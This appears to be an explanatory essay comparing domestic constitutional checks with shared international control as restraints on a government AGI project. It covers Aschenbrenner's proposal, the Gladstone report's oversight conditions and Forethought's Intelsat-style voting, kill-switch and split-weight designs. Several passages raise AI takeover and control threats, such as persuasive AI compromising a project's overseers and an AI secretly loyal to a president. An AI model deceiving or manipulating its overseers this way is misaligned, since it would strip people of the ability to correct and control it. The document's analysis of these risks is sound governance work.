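# Domestic constitutional checks and international accountability as restraints on a government AGI project

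## National and international AGI projects, and what accountability means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. In a national AGI project, one country's government owns, runs or directs the effort to build AGI, whether it founds its own laboratory or takes over existing companies. In an international AGI project, several governments oversee the effort under a treaty or similar agreement, usually through an international body, which is an organisation created by states with its own board and staff.

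AGI might give the government that controls it unusual power. That government could do without many of the officials, soldiers and engineers whose cooperation rulers have always needed, and it might pull so far ahead of other states that none could resist it.

Some writers are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, considers AI of this kind. One of its scenarios is a "US National Project", in which the US government races to develop advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. Such a project would have to avoid war, keep its lead and avoid an authoritarian power grab at home. Barnett and Scher compare it with a coordinated halt, continued private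 development, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI. They rate the risk of "bad lock-in", a harmful order that becomes permanent, as high for the national project and middling for the other three. These ratings are their own judgement, and they favour the halt. Their international option is therefore an agreement to stop development. Others propose a jointly run project, such as an "Intelsat for AGI" modelled on the intergovernmental satellite organisation, which would need a separate assessment.

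Courts, the legislature, elections and the press might restrain an AGI project run by a constitutional state. If an international body ran the project, member governments could monitor it and one another. No international AGI project exists, so most of the evidence on how these two kinds of restraint compare comes from atomic weapons, intelligence agencies and existing international organisations, and none of these precedents fully applies to AGI.

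### The parts and kinds of accountability

Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a "forum", as the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens described it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later account, groups questioning with judging, which leaves three parts: information, judgement and consequences.

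The consequences of being held accountable can be informal as well as legal. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who had to appear before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism and corruption. The publicity alone ruined her public standing. A consequence can also be a veto, where the forum blocks or amends a decision.

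This definition excludes several things that people call accountability. It excludes transparency, because an organisation can publish everything it does without anyone in particular having to examine it. It also excludes orders, budgets and laws that steer an organisation beforehand. Bovens counts those as control, a wider category, and treats accountability as looking back on what an actor has done. Even so, officials who expect a bad verdict will often change course early.

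Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova (2017), in *Constraining Governments*, accept that some acts of accountability involve only information, since an investigative reporter cannot punish a minister. Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, because without it an actor is merely volunteering information. The stricter view is more useful for a government with AGI, because a leader who must report to a committee is not under much restraint if the committee can do nothing about the report.

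Vertical accountability means that those in power answer to citizens, chiefly through elections and public scrutiny, as when townspeople vote out a mayor who let the roads fall apart. Horizontal accountability means that they answer to institutions of comparable standing, as when a court orders a ministry to return a fine it had no right to collect. The distinction comes from the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell, who tried in *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies* (1998) to explain why many countries with fair elections still failed to restrain their presidents. In the outlook he called "delegative", whoever wins an election may govern as he sees fit until the next one, and independent courts or auditors are a nuisance to be ignored at first and neutralised later. Elections are held only periodically, and O'Donnell doubted how well they secured even vertical accountability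 in new democracies.

Authors define vertical and horizontal accountability differently. O'Donnell counts a free press as vertical, along with elections. Lührmann and colleagues put the press and civil society in a separate category, "diagonal" accountability, because they work through voters, parliaments and courts. When journalists expose a corrupt politician, for example, the politician loses office only if party leaders or voters act on the story. Bovens uses "vertical" for any forum with formal power over the actor, including courts, and "horizontal" mostly for accounts that organisations give voluntarily. O'Donnell's definitions are the relevant ones here, but he wrote about agencies inside a single state, and horizontal accountability must also cover fellow member governments in an international body. Lührmann and colleagues built accountability indices for nearly every country since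 1900, but these measure only national governments, so they provide no evidence of how well member governments hold each other accountable.

One institution rarely supplies all three parts. An audit office can uncover waste but relies on parliament to press the minister. O'Donnell concluded that horizontal accountability comes from networks of agencies, with courts making the final decisions, and seldom from an agency acting alone. The table shows who would typically supply each part.

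| Part | Constitutional state | International body |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Ministers' reports to the legislature, audit offices, evidence in court, the press | Staff reports to the board, outside auditors, inspectors where the treaty provides for them |
| Judgement | Legislators, judges, and voters at elections | Member governments' delegates on the board; parliaments and voters only through their own government |
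| Consequences | Courts annul decisions and punish officials; the legislature cuts funds or impeaches; voters remove the government | Members vote a proposal down, replace the head of the body, withhold money or leave |

The table lists only formal powers. O'Donnell required that agencies be willing and able to act as well as legally empowered, and Lührmann and colleagues measure what happens in practice. The international column is more speculative because a treaty could give members much stronger or weaker rights than those listed.

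Bovens also describes two problems that would be worse if several governments ran one laboratory. The first is "many eyes", where an organisation must answer to many forums, each with its own standards. A joint laboratory would have more parties watching it. The second is "many hands", where a forum struggles to find out who in a large organisation did what. In a joint laboratory, each government could also blame the others when something went wrong.

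Bovens's article offers two tests for judging any such arrangement. From what he calls the constitutional perspective, the test is whether a forum has enough investigative power to reveal abuse and strong enough sanctions to deter it. From a democratic perspective, it is whether citizens and their representatives can steer the executive (the president or government, with the departments under them). He suggests that the European Union's agencies do better on the constitutional test than on the democratic one, because courts, an ombudsman and an anti-fraud office watch them, while their link to voters remains very indirect. The same might well be true of an international AGI project.

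### Government involvement in December 2026

Private companies lead the development of frontier AI, and the US government intends to keep it that way. In November 2026, the Department of Justice set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals. Attorney General Todd Blanche said at the time that AI development "will continue to be powered by American innovators", as Engadget reported in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

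The main federal arrangement is a voluntary accord that President Donald Trump and six companies signed at the White House at the end of September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" here is only Trump's new name for AI in general, as the Associated Press explained in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), a report on the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that now coordinates federal AI policy. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) ("Who will watch over artificial intelligence?").

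On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and set dates, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for checking that models do not access digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and each "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

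Of the three parts of accountability, the accord is strongest on information. Judgement is left to an auditor the company hires and a committee of its own board. There are almost no consequences for a breach. A board can dismiss managers and bad publicity can hurt a firm, but the law imposes no penalty. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that Washington was considering giving the agreement legal force, which would fill that gap. This would do little about a national project, however, because the announced commitments all bind companies, and none requires the executive to answer to anybody for its own use of AI.

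Public ownership would involve the government much more closely in AI companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would levy a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales (Associated Press, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, 2026). Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and expects it to pay every American more than $1,000 a year. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people". The government would also receive equal representation on each company's board, according to *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* (PYMNTS).

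Giving the government half the shares and half the board seats would come close to creating a national project, because the government could then direct what the companies build. The bill is unlikely to pass, and TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave it virtually no chance in Congress. The article also noted critics' point that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites with approval, caps its holdings at 10% of any public company.

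Smaller government stakes in AI companies have some unexpected supporters. Trump has spoken of a "partnership with the American public", though his officials disagree about the form. According to TAG24, citing the news outlet Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to put the equity into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. It later offered the government 5% of its own shares, worth about $42.6 billion, according to press reports quoted by the technology blog Techdirt in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Techdirt opposes the idea and sees it as a president demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. A 5% holding would not amount to a national project, but the objection also applies to larger holdings, because shares can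 give the executive branch leverage over a company regardless of what the public receives in dividends.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) went furthest in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likening AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. He and Sanders both start from the danger of private control. If their remedy succeeded, public officials would hold the power instead, and somebody would have to restrain them.

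As of early December 2026 no government appears to have announced a project to build AGI, though a secret project would not be announced. The closest US programme is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads and which some have compared to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. It aims to speed up scientific research. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and industry another $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The stake that OpenAI reportedly offered is worth roughly eight times the agencies' contribution. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request to set aside $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and the programme's director, Darío Gil, said that the programme could not reach its intended scale unless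 Congress made it its own. Bovens would class a budget vote as control, but a legislature that can refuse money is also well placed to demand explanations, provided that it knows about the programme and the programme depends on it for funding.

So far, governments have only talked to each other about AI. Axios reported in September 2026, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the United States and China would hold regular exchanges on AI, and iDNES.cz summed up talks between Trump and Xi Jinping as agreement that safety measures are necessary. A dialogue may produce information, but it does not by itself entitle either government to judge the other's projects or impose consequences.

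### Three positions

Writers who expect governments to play a larger part in AGI projects disagree about what would restrain them. Some think a democracy should rely on its own constitution, because its judges, legislators and voters already have the power to compel answers and to punish. Others think several democratic governments should share control, so that partners could refuse if one leader tried to turn AGI against citizens or neighbouring countries. The most pessimistic think AGI would make both kinds of check ineffective, since each depends on people whom the AI could replace or outpace.

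## The case for relying on a democracy's own constitution

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, made an influential case for putting AGI under a constitutional government. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might continue as contractors, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin are for the Department of Defense.

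Aschenbrenner argued for government control because superintelligence would at first be mainly a weapon, and could make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. Keeping it from Chinese spies would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical protection of data centres, which he thought no company could manage alone. He also argued that competition would tempt companies to skimp on safety, and that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He wanted "a sane chain of command" and compared private control to giving Elon Musk the final say over nuclear weapons.

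Most of Aschenbrenner's argument is against private companies. He did not compare a national project with an international body, and he wanted Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members to join the American effort, partly because allies would provide "helpful checks and balances". The case for relying on the US constitution alone therefore goes further than he did. He also described his main claim as a prediction and admitted that he was not confident a government project would be competent.

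### How the 2024 forecasts have fared

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a post on a personal blog, compares Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to May 2026. The technical forecasts mostly did well. He expected the next generation or two of models to master GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science on which the best model he cited scored about 60%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later scored 94.3%. The political forecasts did badly. The companies did not merge, Congress did not appropriate trillions, no coalition of democracies formed, and Washington loosened the chip export controls he had expected it to tighten.

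One of Aschenbrenner's predictions is harder to check. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) quoted his warning that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Dubach thinks Chinese companies caught up through published papers and reverse engineering, but successful espionage might leave no public trace.

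Aschenbrenner forecast a government project for 2027 or 2028, so he may still be proved right, but the current administration has said it wants to leave AI development to private companies, which is evidence against the forecast. The missing coalition matters most for the question of restraint, because he had counted it among the checks.

### Why a constitution might restrain the project

The case begins with the institutions' record. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years through crazy technological revolutions". He called this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who trusted long-lasting institutions over newly designed ones. Aschenbrenner pointed out that the US military could already kill almost every civilian in the country or seize power, and that laws, courts and officers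 who refuse illegal orders prevent it from doing so. Nobody keeps nuclear weapons in check by giving companies their own arsenals. He contrasted the record of American institutions with that of OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within five days after about 700 employees threatened to resign.

Patel was not convinced. He said American institutions had nearly broken several times, and that their survival doesn't prove they are safe, just as 80 years without a nuclear war doesn't prove that nuclear weapons are safe. He added that most countries have had a worse history, that dictatorship has been the usual form of government, and that any AI that let a CEO stage a coup would let a president do the same. Aschenbrenner replied that the institutions "didn't break the first time they were tested".

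That reply is convincing as a comparison with OpenAI's board, which failed its only test, but it is weaker as evidence about the future. The 200 years include a civil war and come from one country that happened to survive. Recent events give the argument some support. Dubach notes that power changed hands peacefully after the 2024 election, that the Federal Reserve kept its independence under political pressure, and that the Supreme Court ruled against the executive on several procedural questions in 2025. In all these cases, however, the government still needed people to carry out its orders, and AGI might remove that need. Aschenbrenner proposed programming AI systems to follow the constitution, so that they would refuse unlawful orders as officers must. Somebody would still have to decide what the constitution requires and verify that the systems obey it.

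Dubach also turns Burke's ideas against the proposal. Burke distrusted sudden change, and moving the country's AI research under a single wartime-style command within a few years would be very sudden. Long-established courts and Congress would have to supervise something new.

A second advantage of a constitutional state is that its courts can bind individual officials. A judge can order the head of an agency to stop an operation or hand over a document, and can punish an official who refuses. Aschenbrenner expected the courts and the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press, to remain important. International organisations are usually immune from suits in national courts, so a citizen harmed by an international AGI project might have no judge to turn to unless the treaty created one. This advantage depends on citizens being able to get a case heard, which is harder if the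 government can keep the evidence secret.

Voters also find it easier to assign blame to one government. If a national project harmed citizens, the president could not plausibly blame a foreign partner, so Bovens's problem of "many hands" would be less severe than in a joint laboratory. Aschenbrenner also wanted Congress involved, since it would have to approve the money, and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He added in a footnote that even the vice-president had not known about the Manhattan Project, and that this should not be repeated. Voters cannot punish a government for a project they have never heard of. Elections also do not help people abroad, who might have as much to fear from an American AGI as Americans do but cannot vote in the United States.

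The last argument is that a single government could decide faster and keep secrets better than an international project. Aschenbrenner imagined officials who see ambiguous signs that their next AI system may be unsafe and want to delay training it by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the current one. A single government could decide what to do in a day, while delegates to an international board might have to consult their governments first. Each new member country would also give more people access to the project's secrets and add a security service that might fail to protect those secrets.

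Aschenbrenner's own account of the atomic bomb casts doubt on the claim about speed. After Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the government set up a committee that achieved little, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full effort began only in December. A single government can decide quickly once it is convinced, but the American government was convinced later than its ally. The secrecy argument is also weaker if Dubach is right that rivals can reproduce AI advances without stealing anything. AI methods spread through papers, which makes them harder for states to control than scarce materials like uranium and plutonium.

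Speed can also weaken the other restraints, because a president who can act within a day can act before a court hears a case or the public votes.

### Dahl's doubts about international organisations

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave a more general reason to prefer national institutions. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), he argued that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He objected that officials run such bodies apart from domestic democratic institutions and with hardly any participation by ordinary citizens, so citizens can neither hold these bodies to account nor properly debate what they do. *Can International Organisations Be Democratic?* (2019), a later article with almost the same title, summarises two further complaints in this tradition, that other democratic institutions often fail to check international bodies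 and that the staff of these bodies are poorly equipped to find out what the public wants.

Suppose an international AGI body decided to release a powerful system over the objections of most people in one member country. Those people could complain to their government, but it might already have voted against the release and lost. Electing a new government would not change the result.

This objection is serious under Bovens's democratic test but matters less under his constitutional test, which concerns uncovering and deterring abuse. A national AGI project might do poorly on Dahl's criteria too. Specialists would run it, citizens would have no part in its work, and classification would prevent much public debate. An international body should therefore be compared with a secret national weapons programme, where democratic control is already weakest.

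Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2009), in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, made the best-developed reply to critics such as Dahl. They did not claim that international bodies are themselves democracies, and Keohane had written in 2005 that no global public exists. They argued that membership can improve democracy at home, and accused the critics of three mistakes:

- Critics assume that a democracy needs unlimited sovereignty. By accepting limits on itself, a state gains influence over foreign policies that affect its citizens, which widens what voters can choose.
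- Critics idealise domestic institutions, which often have biases and weaknesses that outside commitments could help correct.
- Critics equate democracy with direct participation. Constitutional democracies deliberately keep courts and central banks at a distance from voters in order to protect minorities, resist special interests and improve public debate.

Trade policy is their main example. Members of Congress used to trade favours that raised one another's tariffs, which culminated in the record Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930. A 1934 law let the president negotiate reciprocal cuts with other countries. International rules later reinforced this arrangement, which made it harder for protected industries to impose costs on consumers. Rulings by the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) required even the United States and the European Union to withdraw or revise measures. Governments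 brought 269 complaints in the WTO's first eight years, compared with 535 in the 46 years of the previous system.

The trade example fits AGI poorly in one important respect. As Keohane and his co-authors explain, trade agreements helped partly by moving power from Congress to the president, who represents a broader public than a member of Congress with a local factory to protect. In an AGI project the executive is the main danger, and a treaty that strengthened the president against Congress could increase that danger. The Appellate Body also proved fragile when the United States halted its work in 2019 by blocking the appointment of new members.

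The first of their replies fits AGI better. An American president might accept restrictions on a US project in return for a say over a British or Japanese one, and foreigners would gain some influence over decisions that could endanger them, which a purely national constitution does not give them. Keohane and colleagues concede that gaining these benefits can reduce citizens' control. They also say that an international body, however well-intentioned, should not repeatedly override an informed public that respects rights and has fair representation. They require proper authorisation at home, such as the resolution by which Congress endorsed WTO membership in 1994 after a long public debate. An AGI treaty negotiated in secret would not meet that standard.

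### The Gladstone report's conditions

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, share Aschenbrenner's concern about China but have less faith in existing checks. They define superintelligence as AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. They wrote the report for Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security, after a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists. Many of the interviewees are anonymous and some passages are blacked out, so outsiders cannot verify much of the evidence.

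They want the country to prepare for a national project but do not choose between nationalisation, contracts and looser incentives. If one department were in charge, they think it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, with private laboratories doing most of the technical work and the government limiting itself to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control and the chain of command. They consider an American project much more likely than a Chinese one to have public oversight, but this comparison with a dictatorship does not settle whether an international body would do better.

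They agree that the American constitution's safeguards have held up over time but say that they were not designed for this much power. One person at a computer might launch a crippling cyberattack or a mass persuasion campaign without anyone else approving it or even knowing. A political appointee serving for four years might hold more power than any leader in history. The people in charge could also use the AI to deceive or persuade those meant to supervise them.

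The report therefore calls for additional oversight:

- Checks must be in place before the project needs them. They must cover the superintelligence and any earlier systems with superhuman skills, such as persuasion, that could compromise the project from within.
- The project must be able to halt development if there are signs of a serious security breach, of AI that is too difficult to control, or of oversight that may fail.
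- The oversight team must talk directly and constantly to the technical researchers, so that project leaders cannot filter what it hears.
- Staff must have a duty to report problems, and whistleblowers must have explicit protection.
- The project will need digital chains of custody, and a rule against anyone querying the AI alone once its persuasive ability is high enough.
- The project must ultimately answer to elected representatives, as the military answers to civilian leaders.

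Other parts are still unresolved. Harris and Harris use the nuclear chain of command as a model, where a few people can make narrowly defined decisions immediately and more accountable leaders make the rest. They do not settle how many people should independently approve a major decision, which decisions count as major, or who should test the overseers for signs of duress or foreign influence. They also acknowledge that a launch officer chooses little beyond the target and whether to fire, while someone instructing an AI can ask for almost anything, so the project would need a way to validate the instructions themselves.

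Most of these measures would operate inside the project. They would give overseers much better information, but the chapter on the chain of command does not say who could order a halt and gives no specific task to the courts or any congressional committee. It also accepts that secrecy will keep the controlling group small.

The report's funding advice would weaken one of the outside checks, the project's need to ask Congress for money, which is one of the main restraints Aschenbrenner relied on. Harris and Harris recommend "no-year" funding, which would let the project keep unspent money from year to year, because an annual budget dispute could otherwise freeze its work. They acknowledge that such funding takes some power from Congress. They also suggest paying private investors from the project's profits so that the government doesn't bear the whole cost. Under both measures, the project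 would ask Congress for money less often.

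## The case for control shared by several democratic governments

The government running a national AGI project would also appoint most of the overseers whom Harris and Harris want inside it. If several democracies shared control, some overseers would answer to governments that an American president cannot dismiss. The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, made a detailed case for shared control in a series of notes published in January 2026. They describe the notes as work in progress and do not plan to continue this line of research.

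MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) counts an AI as AGI only if it works more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. MacAskill compares a project shared by several democratic governments with a US-only project, regulated private companies and a project led by the United Nations. He expects a shared project to have more legitimacy than a US-only one and to put tighter limits on any one country. It might also have a longer lead over rivals, which would leave time to pause. But he expects it to be more bureaucratic, and its secrets to be harder to keep.

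### How an AGI project might become a world government

Someone has to decide what an AGI should and should not do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. The board would probably also settle unclear cases and approve later changes. If the developers can make the AGI reliably follow the board's instructions, the board will control the AGI and the systems it builds.

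An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research rapidly produce far more capable ones, could then give the board power over everyone else. The project that MacAskill and Hadshar imagine would be a de facto world government, because it would automate almost the whole economy, quickly build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.

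This depends on AI progress being very fast, lasting a long time and staying inside one project. MacAskill and Hadshar say only that they cannot rule this out, and they also describe a future in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. If Dubach is right about how Chinese companies caught up, progress may not stay inside one project. But the case for partners does not depend on the whole scenario, because a government with a lasting lead in AI could coerce its neighbours without governing them, and they would still want a say in what it did.

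A private company is less likely than a national project to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and take it over. No authority has that power over a national project, although other countries could threaten war or withhold equipment for making chips. A coalition would be even harder for outsiders to restrain, since it would have more military force, fewer adversaries and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. Sharing control might therefore protect the members from one another while leaving everyone else more exposed. Forethought wants non-members to receive large benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty, but non-members would have no vote to enforce those promises.

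MacAskill and Hadshar call their conclusions "weakly held". They claim only that the possibility of a world government makes shared control more desirable, not that shared control is the best option overall. They also concede that putting governments in charge could concentrate power further, because governments face fewer checks than companies do.

### Whether partners would insist on checks

MacAskill expects countries to demand checks and balances before joining a shared project, because each will fear that another could use AGI to disempower it. This is a good answer to O'Donnell's point that overseers must be willing to act as well as legally able to, because a partner government that neglected its oversight might lose its own independence.

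America's allies would need leverage to obtain these checks. They have some, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories cannot currently do without, and many AI researchers are not American. Forethought lists threats the allies might make, such as withholding this equipment, building a rival project or even attacking data centres, but acknowledges that many of these are far from likely today. The leverage could also disappear once the United States has enough chips or can make its own. Allies would have to secure their checks before then, when they might not yet believe that AGI is close.

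Partner governments would also put their own interests first. If a president used AGI only against domestic opponents, the partners might keep quiet to protect their share of the profits. They would have a stronger reason to object to an AI secretly loyal to the president, since it could be used against them too.

### The median leader

MacAskill also argues that few leaders of democracies want authoritarian rule. If so, when a group of these leaders is ranked by how much they want such rule, the median leader is less likely to want it than one picked at random.

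MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, use what they call a very simplified model to illustrate the benefit of having several leaders. They suppose that each democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If *n* countries would have to cooperate to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance that all their leaders would want to is 0.2 to the power of *n*, which is 20% for one country and 0.16% for four. The median argument gives a smaller but still large improvement. Among nine leaders, the median wants autocracy only if at least five do, which would happen about 2% of the time on the same assumptions.

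The 20% is a guess, and both calculations assume that one leader's ambitions are independent of another's. But a war, depression or international political movement could make every leader more likely to want autocracy. If there is a one-in-ten chance of an event that raises each leader's probability to 80%, and the probability is otherwise about 13%, the average is still 20%, but the chance that four leaders all want autocracy rises to about 4%. Sharing control would still reduce the risk to a fifth of that with one leader, but the remaining risk would be roughly 26 times the figure for independent leaders.

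There are good reasons to expect such correlation. In a comment on MacAskill and Hadshar's note, a reader using the name Ebenezer Dukakis argued that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with political opponents at home. National elections might then become contests for control of the project, and the same faction could win several of them. One government could also create correlation by using the AI to persuade or blackmail the leaders of the others.

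The model also leaves out leaders who don't want autocracy but go along with it out of fear or to keep the benefits of membership. If they stay silent, they can be as useful to an aspiring dictator as leaders who share his aims.

MacAskill and Hadshar would limit control to democracies partly because of public opinion. They report that 64% of people in a survey of 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. This supports their choice of members, but 31% is still a large minority, and support for such rule could grow in several member countries at once.

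### The "Intelsat for AGI" design

The project's voting rules determine how many leaders would have to cooperate. MacAskill took his proposed rules from Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. The main idea, as Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains, is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

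Five of the nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would join because of their place in the chip supply chain. Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, would be excluded from the founding group in the hope that China might join later.

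The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI and divide its equity as follows:

- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other eight founders would hold 15% between them.
- Countries "in good standing" would receive 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. These are countries that have neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member.
- Later members would buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy shares and collect profits but would have no votes.

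Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty attached to the proposal limits the training of any one model to 10^27 arithmetic operations, and anyone who wanted to exceed that would need the project's approval and have to accept oversight. The arrangement would be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

### What the votes would allow

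Votes follow equity, so the United States would hold at least 52% of them and could carry every ordinary decision alone. The argument about the median leader does not help here, since the United States would itself be the median voter.

Major decisions would be harder to pass. They include what the AI is trained to value, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In Forethought's summary of the design, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so six of the nine founders would have to agree and any four could block it. The Five Eyes countries could not pass one without another founder, and New Zealand's consent would count as much as America's toward the six. If each leader independently had a 20% chance of wanting an autocracy, the chance that six leaders would all want one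 is about 1 in 16,000.

The draft treaty is weaker. It requires two-thirds of the vote share for a major decision but does not mention the founders' agreement. Whether the United States could reach two-thirds alone would then depend on who bought the remaining shares and whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carried votes.

| Buyer of the 23% | Votes for the reserved 10% | US share of votes | Two-thirds alone? |
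|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries | Yes | 52/100 = 52% | No |
| Other countries | No | 52/90 = 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 52/67 = 77.6% | Yes |

These figures assume that the other founders' 15% is a joint total, since otherwise the shares would add up to more than 100%. They also assume that "two-thirds" means two-thirds of existing votes. If it means two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares, 52% would never be enough. It is unclear whether the reserved 10% carries votes. The draft takes votes away only from companies and individuals, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a country can be in good standing without being a member.

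Companies would probably not buy the entire 23%. But the shares would go on sale in stages, and if the reserved shares carried votes and unsold shares did not, the United States would also hold 52 of 77 votes before the first sale. It could no longer pass major decisions alone once other countries had bought more than one percentage point of equity, or more than 11 points if the reserved shares had no votes. The project might choose a company and set its first rules for the AI during this early period.

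Adding the founders' agreement to the treaty would close this gap. Another gap is that neither of the two lists of major decisions mentions starting a training run or makes clear whether using a model inside the project counts as deploying it. During an intelligence explosion, the most important use of an AI might be to design its successor, and the United States might be able to order that by an ordinary vote. The draft requires two-thirds support for a policy on when development may proceed safely, and that policy could be written to cover these cases.

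### Kill switches and divided weights

Voting rules restrain a government only if it obeys them. MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the data centres once AGI exists, and proposes two physical safeguards. The project would put half of its computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding countries, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the weights.

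Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests using Shamir's secret sharing to divide a decryption key among the founders, so that a set number of them must cooperate to recover it. The method hides the key as one value of a mathematical curve and gives each founder a different point on that curve. With nine founders and a threshold of six, any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while five reveal nothing about it.

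The method protects stored weights better than weights in use. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so a government that seized the building while the model was running might be able to copy them. MacAskill proposes the plan only if it is technically feasible.

MacAskill admits that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" the kill switches. As a fallback, he proposes that each founder own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy its own if others broke the agreement. Partners could then reduce the project's computing power but could not stop the part that the United States owned. The original switches would be a much stronger restraint, but if a single leader could use them alone, any founder could halt the project by mistake or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. The draft treaty contains neither the kill switches nor the divided weights.

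MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option. He worries that such an arrangement would be very unusual, that bureaucracy would lead to bad decisions, and that power would be more concentrated than under well-regulated private development. He has also "become more hesitant" since first writing the note, because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be relatively muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve the problem of making AI follow its developers' intentions. Both changes weaken the case for any government project, national or international. He still thinks the details are worth working out in case political opinion shifts suddenly.

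### What happened at the original Intelsat

Intelsat, a satellite system shared by several countries, is the main evidence that the United States might accept limits on a technology it leads. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Congress committed the country to a shared system in 1962, before the government had consulted its partners. The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and did not want the telephone company AT&T to have a monopoly. It signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964.

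Votes depended on expected use of the network. The United States had 60.1% at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5% later. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so the United States had to win over at least one European country. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely.

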